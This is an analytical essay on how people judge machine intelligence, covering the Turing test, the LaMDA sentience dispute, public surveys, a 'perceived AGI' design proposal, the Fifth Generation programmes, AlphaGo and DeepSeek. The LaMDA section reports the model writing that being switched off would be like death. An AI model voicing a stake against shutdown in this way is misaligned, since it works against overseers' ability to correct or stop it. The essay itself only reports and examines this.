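For decades people held that a machine that passed the Turing test would have to count as intelligent. When a system passed under reasonable conditions, the argument about AGI continued much as before. The dispute over GPT-6 Astra in 2026 is about puzzle scores and how much work the model can do unsupervised.

This is partly because the test measures resemblance to a person. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on games and machine learning, points out that some human behaviour is unintelligent and some intelligent behaviour is inhuman, such as doing long sums quickly without mistakes. To pass, a program has to hide that skill. In Jones and Bergen's results, judges chose GPT-4o, one of the most capable models of 2024, about as often as ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. GPT-4o could write working software and explain a contract, while ELIZA could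 only rearrange sentences.

Another difficulty is that the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, from 36% to 73%, while teaching the model only how to present itself. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* concludes that such passes show only that developers can optimise an AI for a very simple version of the test, at which human judges do badly. This goes a little too far, because LLaMa also had a persona and did much worse than GPT-4.5. Playing a consistent character for five minutes while a stranger tries to catch you out takes skill with language, though AGI requires many other skills as well.

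Whether a machine passes also depends on who asks the questions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) distinguishes between the clues in a machine's answers and a judge's ability to use them. In its experiments, people found GPT-5's answers harder to identify than GPT-4's. When the models acted as interrogators, GPT-5 was better than GPT-4 at telling human answers from machine ones. A judge can miss clues that are there, so a better judge might reach the opposite verdict on the same machine.

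People's existing views of AI may also affect how they judge its writing. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked participants to rate the logic of two unlabelled texts, one written by a person and one by an AI. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's. Those who preferred the AI's text praised its evidence, although the AI had invented the studies it cited, while those who preferred the human's text complained that the AI gave too little evidence. Cun and colleagues attribute the difference to the participants' existing views of AI. That is plausible, but people asked to justify a score will usually find reasons that fit it, and a single pair of texts can't show how general the effect is. If Cun and colleagues are right, a sceptic and an enthusiast could read the same transcript and each become more confident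 in their original view.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, a software engineer at Google, talked with a language model for far longer than five minutes. In 2021 he began testing LaMDA, an unreleased model that Google had built for conversation, to see whether it would produce hateful or discriminatory language. When he talked to it about religion, it wrote about its rights and personhood. It also wrote that being switched off would be like death, and its replies changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. In June 2022 he told the Washington Post that if he hadn't known what LaMDA was, he would have thought it was a seven- or eight-year-old child who happened to know physics. He had concluded that it was a person, and said he had done so as a priest, not a scientist.

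Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own, which is different from claiming that it was AGI. A mouse is presumably sentient but can't do most human cognitive tasks, and an AGI might do all of them without being sentient.

Google said that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. It put him on leave and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules. Google had obvious reasons not to want a sentient product, so its denial should not count for much without outsiders' arguments. The linguist Emily Bender said that machines could now generate words mindlessly, but people had not learned to stop imagining a mind behind them. Gary Marcus called the claim nonsense. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that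 some commentators dismissed the claim as premature, while others complained that it distracted from more urgent risks.

The transcript Lemoine published had some of the same weaknesses as Weizenbaum's. He and a collaborator had joined several conversations together and edited their own questions, though they said they had not edited LaMDA's answers. Early on, he told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly will tend to agree. The writer Janelle Shane illustrated this by asking another language model, GPT-3, what it was like to be a squirrel, and it answered as if it were one.

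LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often describe their fears and insist that they are persons. It could have produced the same sentences whether or not it felt anything, so the transcript was almost worthless as evidence for or against its sentience.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas was one of the two Google managers who examined and rejected Lemoine's claim. He had just written in The Economist that he increasingly felt he was talking to something intelligent when he talked to LaMDA, and a year later he and Peter Norvig argued that such models were already AGI. He evidently thought a machine could have general intelligence without being a person. Much of the public may not separate the two as clearly.

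### What people attribute to AI systems

Surveys on whether people think AI has subjective experience seem to disagree widely, largely because their questions differ. In 2023 Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 American adults to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale. About two-thirds rated it above the minimum, and people who used ChatGPT more tended to give higher ratings. In the Sentience Institute's AIMS survey of the same year, about a fifth of American adults said that some existing AI was sentient. In May 2024 Dreksler and colleagues asked 825 American adults for the probability that some AI system already had subjective experience, and the median answer was 5%.

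These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that a machine has experiences would probably choose a point above the bottom of Colombatto and Fleming's scale, but answer no in a yes-or-no survey. The mean answer to Dreksler and colleagues was 16%, three times the median, so a minority must have given much higher figures. It would therefore be wrong to report either that most people think ChatGPT is conscious or that hardly anybody does. The link with use is also ambiguous. Talking to ChatGPT might persuade people that it has experiences, or people who are inclined to think so might enjoy talking to it more.

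The AIMS survey also covered when the public expected AGI to arrive. In 2023, the median forecast was two years, or about 2025, compared with five years for sentient AI.

Dreksler and colleagues put the same questions to 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences:

| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Median chance that an AI had subjective experience in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
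| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Median chance that no AI ever will | 10% | 25% |

The two groups' views are surprisingly close, though the researchers were less inclined than the public to think that AI would never have subjective experience. They differed more on whether certain kinds of work require it. Most members of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. The survey found no ability that most researchers thought required it. Someone with the public's view who meets an AI that does good therapy could therefore argue that it must have feelings, while most researchers would just think it was good at therapy. These judgements might depend less on familiarity with the technology than on a person's assumptions about what intelligent work involves. Neither group was very confident that people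 would be able to tell if an AI did have experiences, and both put the chance at a median of 60%.

These surveys are two or three years old and cover earlier models. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 200 American adults about social intelligence, roughly the ability to read other people and respond suitably. About 89% said they had encountered an AI they considered socially intelligent, nearly always a chatbot, and 63.5% agreed that current AI agents in general have this ability. Only two people objected that no AI could have it.

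Participants based these judgements mostly on what the systems did. When they described in their own words what made an AI seem socially intelligent, 36% mentioned handling a conversation well, 31.5% mentioned a natural way of speaking, and just under a quarter mentioned competence at a task. They were evenly split on whether AI agents act with purpose and follow their own intentions. Whether they thought the agents socially intelligent correlated only weakly with that belief (0.37, where 1 would be a perfect match), and much more strongly with the belief that agents recognise emotions and respond to them well (0.64).

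People can evidently credit a machine with social intelligence without believing it wants anything. But Mathur and colleagues gave participants definitions and pictures before asking the questions, which may have encouraged them to think in terms of behaviour. Half of the participants, who were recruited through Prolific, used a chatbot every day, and the researchers do not treat the sample as representative of the country.

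### A proposal about "perceived AGI"

If people judge machines by how they behave in conversation, a developer could try to make a system seem more like a mind without making it any more capable. Cochinescu (2026), in *Perceived AGI*, proposes a way to do this. He starts from the observation that current models are very able but still come across as flat, and suggests that they lack four attitudes which people treat as signs of an inner life:

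- **Time:** the system has a rhythm of its own and seems to exist between conversations.
- **Truth:** it admits doubt and visibly changes its mind.
- **Entropy:** it varies what it says while keeping a recognisable character.
- **Love:** it is partial to one particular user, and the relationship develops.

He chose these labels loosely, but each attitude must be something a developer can increase or decrease without changing the underlying model. Truth, for example, is distinct from accuracy, because two copies of a model could be right equally often while only one of them ever says that it is unsure. Users would notice the attitudes in the content of messages, in the system's initiative (such as writing unprompted) and in its cadence (such as pauses, afterthoughts and sending two messages in a row).

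Cochinescu makes six predictions about how strongly users will attribute an inner life to a system:

1. A system with all four attitudes will score higher than one that lacks some of them.
2. Each attitude will make its own contribution.
3. A system that takes the initiative will score higher than one that only replies.
4. A system with a varied cadence will score higher than one that sends a single reply to each message.
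5. Expressing the attitudes will raise the score even when memory and planning stay the same.
6. The four together will have a greater effect than the sum of their separate effects.

Nobody has tested any of them yet. Cochinescu considers the third and fourth ready for an experiment, but the others must wait until he works out how to add and remove truth, entropy and love. He has built a prototype for time but has not tested whether it changes what users perceive. He plans to run the study on a companion app he operates, once it has enough users, which gives him a commercial interest in the result. He says an independent ethics body would oversee consent.

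Earlier research offers mixed support. Cochinescu cites a study in which characters in a virtual world were no more believable when they acted on their own motives. But a quarter of the participants in the survey by Mathur and colleagues mentioned unprompted help as a sign of social intelligence. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt comes closest to the experiment Cochinescu has in mind, because it changed only how GPT-4.5 presented itself. It had a very large effect, but the judges were deciding which of two partners was human, and some may have chosen GPT-4.5 without thinking about an inner life.

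He also proposes that developers abandon a design if users stop perceiving a mind once they learn how the effect works, because such a design depends on concealment. The Turing test could never include this safeguard. Weizenbaum's secretary might have kept typing to ELIZA even under this rule, since she knew what it was from the start.

The term "perceived AGI" is broader than what Cochinescu proposes to measure, which is whether users attribute an inner life to a machine. People attribute one to dogs and babies without thinking that either could do most human jobs. To find out whether these cues also make a system seem generally intelligent, his study would have to ask participants separately what they think the system can do. He does plan to record how competent users think it is, but mainly to rule out perceived competence as the explanation for their belief that it has a mind.

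## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the Western response

At a conference in October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a national project to develop a new generation of computers, alongside projects in supercomputing and robotics, according to *Introduction to the fifth generation*. Unlike Rosenblatt and Weizenbaum, MITI had only a plan, not a program that other people could watch or use. Many people abroad took the plan as a sign that Japan would soon lead the world in machine intelligence. Within three years the United States, Britain and the European Community had all started large programmes of their own.

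### What Japan planned

MITI distinguished four earlier generations of computers by their electronic parts: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips that held a whole processor. It defined the fifth by its ability to reason from stored knowledge and handle human language well enough to translate it. In 1982 the government and Japanese manufacturers set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. ICOT's *Aim of the Project* describes "logical inference using knowledgebases" as the core of future computing, and says that ICOT would build a prototype by the end of the project.

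The project used logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, instead of carrying out a list of instructions as in a conventional program. Suppose a program contains the facts that Hana is a parent of Ken and Ken is a parent of Yui, and the rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. When a user asks who Yui's grandparent is, the computer puts Yui in place of Z, searches for a parent of Yui and finds Ken, then searches for a parent of Ken and finds Hana. When several rules might apply, different processors can try them at the same time, which is why ICOT wanted parallel machines.

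If ten rules could apply at every step of this kind of search, a computer a thousand times faster can look only three steps further ahead in the same time. The computer also has only the facts and rules people have given it. The project called its goal "knowledge information processing", which suggested artificial intelligence but set no standard for a machine to meet.

### How the plan became a threat

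Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. After visiting Japan, he and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 arguing, in a martial tone, that the Japanese were about to take over artificial intelligence, a technology that Americans had invented. *The fifth generation* (Feigenbaum and McCorduck, 1984), an extract printed in the magazine Creative Computing, begins with Sun Tzu on the value of knowledge in war and mentions that Japanese naval officers memorised his treatise during the Second World War.

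Feigenbaum also took his case to Congress, where he told a House committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable", according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American response. One of the bodies he recommended to respond to Japan was the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, formerly ARPA), which had funded his research for years.

Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but legislators and their staff listened. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide to the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the agency seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Battista expected Japan to do to the American computer industry what it had done to the American car industry. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a new computing programme, and Battista urged him to spend substantially more.

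Battista's comparison had some merit, because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips in about a decade. But they had done so by manufacturing a known product well, whereas nobody knew how to build a reasoning machine. Japan's industrial record was therefore good evidence that it would make cheap, reliable computers, but much weaker evidence that it would make computers that could reason.

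### The American programmes

Industry moved first, early in 1982, when William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Orlando, Florida. They formed the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium in which competing companies would share the cost of long-term research. Nineteen companies had joined by the time it opened in September 1983. In 1984 Congress passed a law that reduced the damages such ventures could face in antitrust cases.

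Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, drafted what became the Strategic Computing Initiative. His first version, in September 1982, proposed spending $648 million to $730 million over six years and justified it by competition with Japan. Kahn wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general-purpose AI technology, which he called "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By his May 1983 draft, he had replaced Japan with the Soviet Union as the rival.

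The official plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), put the cost at about $600 million for the first five years. It promised computers with "human-like, 'intelligent' capabilities for planning and reasoning" and described three military applications: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle. Its executive summary justifies the program on grounds of national security and economic strength and does not mention Japan, though the plan's subtitle, "New-Generation Computing Technology", echoes ICOT's name. Each application suited a different armed service, and *Computer technology*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Roland and Shiman's history, describes the three as "intended to appeal to the military services".

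The vehicle is an example of how far the plan exceeded existing technology. It was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, choosing its own route and avoiding obstacles. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules that could apply rules 7,000 times a second. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied rules 50 to 100 times a second.

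President Reagan signed the act that funded the programme in December 1983. A year later, two members of a Pentagon advisory panel objected that artificial intelligence was less ready than DARPA supposed. One of them, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's best-known mainframe, thought the plan favoured "the glamorous and speculative" over what could be done. He recommended powerful small computers instead, which companies were already improving for the market.

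### Britain and Europe

Japan had invited Britain to take part in its project, and a British delegation of officials, academics and business people attended the 1981 conference. Britain chose instead to start its own scheme, the Alvey Programme, in 1984. A decade after the Lighthill cuts, the government was funding AI again, now called knowledge engineering. Also in 1984, the European Community began ESPRIT, a broader programme of joint research in information technology.

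| Programme | Dates | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion |
| MCC, United States | From 1983 | $300 million in its first eight years |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1 billion |
| Alvey, Britain | 1984–1990 | £350 million, of which government paid £200 million |
| ESPRIT, European Community (first phase) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion ecus, half from Community funds |

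The Japanese project was smaller than the alarm suggested. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts its budget to about $417 million and says it employed around 100 young engineers. Strategic Computing alone cost more than twice as much, although it also paid for chips and computers with no connection to AI. The encyclopedia article *Fifth Generation Computer* puts the Japanese project's annual spending at less than 1% of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development.

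### The downturn of the late 1980s

Some researchers foresaw trouble while funding was still rising. The phrase "AI winter" dates from a 1984 panel at the main American AI conference, where speakers warned that businesses expected too much of AI.

Much of the excitement concerned expert systems, and DARPA wanted a generic one that could do any expert's job if given the right rules. It hired two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which both relied on Feigenbaum and other Stanford researchers. The goal was a set of cooperating expert systems with 30,000 rules, applying 12,000 a second. Neither company delivered it. Teknowledge produced a tool that the Navy used to prototype a planning system, but the company could not sell the tool commercially. IntelliCorp improved its existing product, then largely went back to building custom systems for individual clients.

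Jack Schwartz, a mathematician and computer scientist from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in 1987. He had argued that expert systems worked because programmers wrote clever software for narrow tasks, and that AI had found no principles that carried over from one task to another. On his first trip to the West Coast, he sat at one end of a hotel dining hall while each contractor stood at the other and justified the work in fifteen minutes or less. He told Teknowledge and IntelliCorp to expect no further support once their current contracts ended. His manner may have been harsh, but his diagnosis fit the results of both companies, which could build useful systems for particular customers but not a general system.

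The commercial market was shrinking too. AI companies had sold specialised computers called Lisp machines, named after the programming language they ran, but only about 7,000 existed by 1988. Ordinary workstations then became fast enough to do the same work. Investors lost patience with start-ups that had not shipped the products they promised, and many of these companies closed. Haigh regards this collapse as the real AI winter.

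ICOT also relied on specialised hardware. It built five models of its parallel inference machine, the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, a site run by Japan's computing society. By the time the project ended in 1992, the industry had moved towards general-purpose computers, which were cheaper and improved faster. The project advanced the theory of parallel logic programming and trained a group of engineers, but it produced no commercial successor.

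Strategic Computing ended in June 1993 without producing the machine intelligence it had promised. Its most obvious success was in parallel computers. One that Intel developed under a DARPA contract set a speed record in May 1991, at 8.6 billion arithmetic operations a second. Such machines were difficult to program for AI, because much symbolic reasoning goes step by step and is hard to divide among processors. DARPA gradually turned to large scientific calculations, which suited the hardware better. Like Japan, the United States had set out to build reasoning machines and ended up with fast parallel computers.

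Alvey ended in 1990, and ESPRIT continued until the late 1990s. MCC's best-known AI project, Cyc, tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter everyday knowledge by hand. Cyc became a separate company in the 1990s, and MCC's members voted to close the consortium in 2000.

### A reaction to Japan or a pretext

Judging by the dates, governments and companies almost certainly reacted to Japan's plan rather than to results. Norris held his meeting before ICOT had built anything, and DARPA finished its own plan in the second year of Japan's ten-year project. Announcing a plan like Japan's is weak evidence of a coming lead, because a ministry pursuing the wrong approach would have published much the same document as one about to succeed.

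It is harder to tell how much Japan mattered to the decisions. Cooper told Roland and Shiman that "we trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies", and that he had used the argument unashamedly in private talks with members of Congress. He and Kahn had visited Japan and concluded that its researchers were far behind and heading in the wrong direction. Cooper thought the Japanese mainly wanted machine translation. He claimed to have made the trip to collect material for the argument.

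That is close to a confession, but Cooper gave it after the Fifth Generation had failed, when it was easy to say he had never been worried. Documents from the time are better evidence, and they mostly support him. Kahn had made a larger budget a condition of taking his job in 1979, two years before the announcement in Tokyo. He wanted to make up for cuts in the mid-1970s and thought several technologies were ready to exploit. He also switched easily from citing Japan to citing the Soviet Union, which suggests that neither rival was his main reason. Reagan was already increasing military spending very quickly, so DARPA had a good chance of getting more money anyway.

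Others were sincerely worried about the Fifth Generation, particularly Richard DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon. Michael Dertouzos, who directed MIT's computer science laboratory, wrote to the presidents of computer companies about it, and his warnings helped bring about the meeting that led to MCC. He feared that Japan would bring American research to market first, which it could do without building a machine that could think. Congress seems to have been the most convinced, and Cooper could use Japan as a pretext because legislators did not share his private opinion of the project.

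Legislators who wanted to know how close Japan was to machine intelligence had to rely mostly on experts who would benefit from a particular answer. Dertouzos's and Feigenbaum's laboratories both received DARPA money, so both men stood to gain if Congress took the threat seriously. Minsky and Papert had also stood to gain when they played down the perceptron. Neither case shows that the experts were insincere.

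The case that governments already had a motive to spend money is at least as strong in Europe. The British government was already trying to keep ICL, the country's main computer manufacturer, in business. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, had begun bringing the heads of large electronics companies together around 1980, before Japan's announcement. Both wanted to protect domestic companies from American as well as Japanese competitors, and would have had that reason to spend money even if Japan had not announced plans for intelligent machines.

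## AlphaGo and DeepSeek as "Sputnik moments"

A "Sputnik moment" is an event that people read as proof that a rival state is ahead, and that prompts a national effort to catch up. The phrase refers to the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Commentators have applied it to two events in AI. In March 2016, audiences in China and South Korea could watch a program called AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In January 2025, investors reacted to DeepSeek R1, a cheap Chinese AI model, by selling shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia, which lost about $590 billion in market value in a day. Both events involved working systems. In the early 1980s, by contrast, Western governments started large computing programmes in response to a Japanese plan, before Japan had built anything.

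### Why Go seemed out of reach

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves per turn, and a game lasts about 150 turns, so there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, ways a game could go. Chess has about 35 legal moves per turn and lasts about 80 turns, which gives roughly 10^123 possible games. No computer could examine more than a tiny fraction of the possible games in either case, so a program has to look a few moves ahead and judge who is winning.

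In chess, programmers could write a decent rule for judging who is ahead, starting with the value of the pieces left on each side. In Go, all stones are worth the same, and a stone's importance can depend on others on the far side of the board. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the principles of good play were "more qualitative and mysterious than in chess". Before 2015, programs could beat top professionals only with a head start of four or five stones, and most experts thought an even match was at least five years away.

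### How AlphaGo chose its moves

DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014, replaced the hand-written judgement with neural networks. These were distant descendants of Rosenblatt's perceptron, but with many trainable layers. A "policy network" gave each legal move in a position a probability. It learned first from about 30 million moves in games between strong human players, and then by playing against other versions of itself. A "value network" estimated who would win from a given position.

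AlphaGo combined the two with Monte Carlo tree search, a method of looking ahead through many trial sequences of moves. At each step of a trial, it followed the move with the highest score, where roughly

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of earlier trials of that move, P is the move's probability from the policy network, N is the number of trials that have passed through the position, n is the number of those that used this move, and c is a constant. When a trial reached a new position, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimate with the result of a very fast game played to the end, and used the combined value to update Q for every move in the trial. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

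Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 trials. Move A has a P of 0.5, and its 80 trials have averaged a 52% win rate. Move B has a P of 0.1, and its 20 trials have averaged 55%. A scores 0.52 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.58, and B scores 0.55 + 0.1 × 10/21, or about 0.60, so the next trial goes to B. As trials accumulate, their results count for more relative to the network's initial estimate.

AlphaGo could find moves that people would not. In the second game against Lee Sedol, it played move 37, which its designers estimated a human would choose about once in 10,000 similar games. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a member of the team recalls spending an hour or two trying to work out what the program's plan might be. He didn't grasp how unexpected the move was until he saw articles and even T-shirts about it.

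*Learning to Play* describes AlphaGo's performance as a surprise to researchers, but traces its techniques to many years of earlier work. DeepMind made these techniques work together at a much higher level than anyone had before.

### The matches

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016. Lee Sedol, a South Korean with 18 international titles, was a much stronger player than Fan and expected to beat AlphaGo in a landslide. AlphaGo won their match 4–1 in Seoul between 9 and 15 March.

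In the fourth game, Lee found a brilliant 78th move. AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% on the next turn, but it collapsed at move 87, and the program then played a string of very bad moves and lost. Even so, the Korea Baduk Association awarded it an honorary top rank for its "sincere efforts" to master the game, a small example of people describing a program as they would a person.

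In May 2017 an improved version of AlphaGo played Ke Jie of China, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen. It won all three games, the first by half a point, the smallest possible margin. That margin is a poor measure of how close the game was, because AlphaGo was built to maximise its chance of winning, not the size of its lead. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by twenty.

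*Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) proposes comparing AI systems by how much they learn for themselves and how well they generalise. AlphaGo had learned far more for itself than Deep Blue, but it could not play chess. A successor, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, with separate training for each. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, said that board games were "more or less done" and it was time to move on.

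### South Korea's "AlphaGo shock"

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game in Seoul, President Park Geun-hye announced that South Korea would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI over five years. According to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*, she called the country "ironically lucky" that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

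Behind the Black's *South Korea commits almost a billion dollars to AI research*, a blog post quoting the journal Nature, describes widespread public concern about what AI could do and worry in newspaper headlines that South Korea was falling behind in a crucial industry. Money for Korean AI companies might ease the second concern, but it would do little to reassure people frightened by AI itself. Some academics also complained about how much of the money was going to industry.

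Officials probably had proposals ready, since they could hardly have designed a five-year programme in two days. But the match seems to have mattered a good deal. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the NZ Herald that the government had paid little attention to investing in AI before the match, and that it had become "a popular government catchphrase" afterwards.

### Was AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment?

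Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing, made the best-known version of this claim in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He writes that the 2016 match drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers and that China "plunged into an artificial intelligence fever" overnight. Chinese coverage of the first game reached about 60 million people. Five games with audiences of that size would total 300 million, so his figure may count many people several times. Either way, the Chinese audience was far larger than that of the English-language broadcast, which peaked at about 100,000.

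Far fewer people in China could watch their own champion, Ke Jie, lose to AlphaGo. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reports that the government blocked live coverage of his defeat. By contrast, no official could have stopped Americans from looking for Sputnik in the night sky in 1957.

Less than two months after that match, China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. It set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) a year. The short gap makes the match look like the cause, and the South China Morning Post's *Here’s why China may regret the Pyrrhic victory* asked whether it was a coincidence. A longer chronology makes that link much less likely:

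| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2006 | A 15-year Chinese science plan gives priority to smart sensors and robots |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three Chinese agencies issue a five-year robotics plan |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year AI plan |
| July 2016 | China lists 15 scientific "megaprojects", none of them devoted to AI |
| October–December 2016 | The Obama administration publishes three reports on AI |
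| February 2017 | China adds "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" as a sixteenth megaproject |
| March 2017 | China's science minister says a national AI plan will appear soon |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council issues the plan |

Yujia He (2017), in *How China is preparing for an AI-powered Future*, reported the minister's promise before the plan came out. The Ke Jie match therefore can't have been the reason for writing it, though it may have affected the final wording or the publicity. (Even the publication date varies between sources. *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025) gives 8 July, while DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives 20 July.)

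The 2016 match is a better candidate, since officials had sixteen months to respond to it. Two professors who advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the match had been a Sputnik moment. Their testimony is valuable because they were close to the decision. But Quartz, Axios and an article carried by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, all repeated the newspaper's account, so all four reports rest on the same two advisers, whom the newspaper did not name.

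*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) cites the same interview but gives the match a smaller role. It calls the match "one turning point" and argues that the plan formalised work that ministries, local governments and companies had already begun. Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month earlier. According to Yujia He, China was already producing more AI research than the United States by 2014. The agencies that issued plans in April and May 2016 had probably started drafting them before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol.

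American policy may have mattered as much as the match. Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* names the Obama administration's reports as a second trigger, and Ding finds evidence that Chinese planners used American strategy as a reference point. The timing of the megaprojects fits this account fairly well, since AI did not have its own project four months after the Seoul match but got one soon after the American reports. Chinese scientists were also making the case for AI. Pan (2016), in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, suggested how to develop a new stage of AI in China, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed the project that the government added.

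*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explains the plan without mentioning AlphaGo. Creemers describes it as "not a moonshot" but a product of central planning, which officials hoped would help with problems such as the cost of healthcare in an ageing country. Triolo and Webster think the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, used AI to stay relevant. The omission is only weak evidence against the match's importance, because the paper mainly explains what the plan contained and whom it served. The ministry could also have found AlphaGo very useful for promoting AI.

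There is still a reasonable case that AlphaGo was a Sputnik moment for China. The Council on Foreign Relations published an argument that Sputnik frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was critical and that they were behind in it. AlphaGo arguably showed China the same about AI, in a game that the Chinese had played for thousands of years. The military researcher Elsa Kania told Boston Global Forum that success at Go could imply that AI might help make decisions in war. In the plan itself, the State Council acknowledged that China had produced no major original results in AI and lagged in advanced chips.

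The match probably made AI a higher priority for Chinese officials and investors who were already interested in it. Calling it a "Sputnik moment" overstates its part in the plan, and Kai-Fu Lee himself concedes that the excitement "didn't quite rival" the American reaction in 1957. The label fits South Korea better, because its government responded within days and its president said it had needed the shock.

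Some people also had reasons to favor the comparison. Kai-Fu Lee invested in Chinese AI start-ups, and the Council on Foreign Relations piece cited China's awakening in arguing for a surge in American funding. Meng (2023), in *This is China's Sputnik moment*, found that international capital and the Chinese state had come to talk about AI in similar ways. Some commentators soon called China's plan a Sputnik moment for Washington. Ding later told the Future of Life Institute that important actors would treat China as a bogeyman or a wake-up call even if its abilities fell short of the hype.

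### What DeepSeek R1 did and cost

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company funded by a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced this approach with o1 four months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for o1. DeepSeek also let anyone download R1 and use it commercially.

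DeepSeek published much of its method, which o1's developers had not. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and software checks which are right. The training procedure then compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like the right ones. The method is cheap because nobody needs to grade the reasoning. It works best for subjects such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1 was worse at using software tools and at long conversations than V3, the ordinary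 language model it was built on.

Many reports said that R1 had cost less than $6 million, but that figure was for V3. DeepSeek estimated that V3's final training run took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, which at $2 an hour comes to $5.58 million. The company explicitly left out earlier research and experiments, and the sum does not cover salaries or the purchase of the chips. In September 2025 DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. Comparing these sums with an American laboratory's whole budget is misleading because they cover only part of DeepSeek's spending.

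In late January 2025, days after R1's release, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote that V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the existing downward trend. Amodei was a competitor and wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, but DeepSeek's published figures are consistent with what he wrote about cost.

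### A day on the stock market

DeepSeek's app topped Apple's American download chart on the weekend after R1's release. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" on 26 January. The next day Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, wiping out roughly $590 billion of its market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered on the American market.

Investors feared that laboratories would buy fewer chips if they could train good models with fewer. But demand could still rise. If each task needs a tenth of the computing power and people request twenty times as many tasks, demand for chips doubles. Within two weeks, Alphabet and Amazon had announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion in 2025, largely on data centres. By late June, Nvidia's shares had reached a new record.

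The fall on 27 January came oddly late. DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost in late December and released R1 a week before the fall, and specialists were already discussing both. The main new information for investors that day was that people other than specialists were now paying attention.

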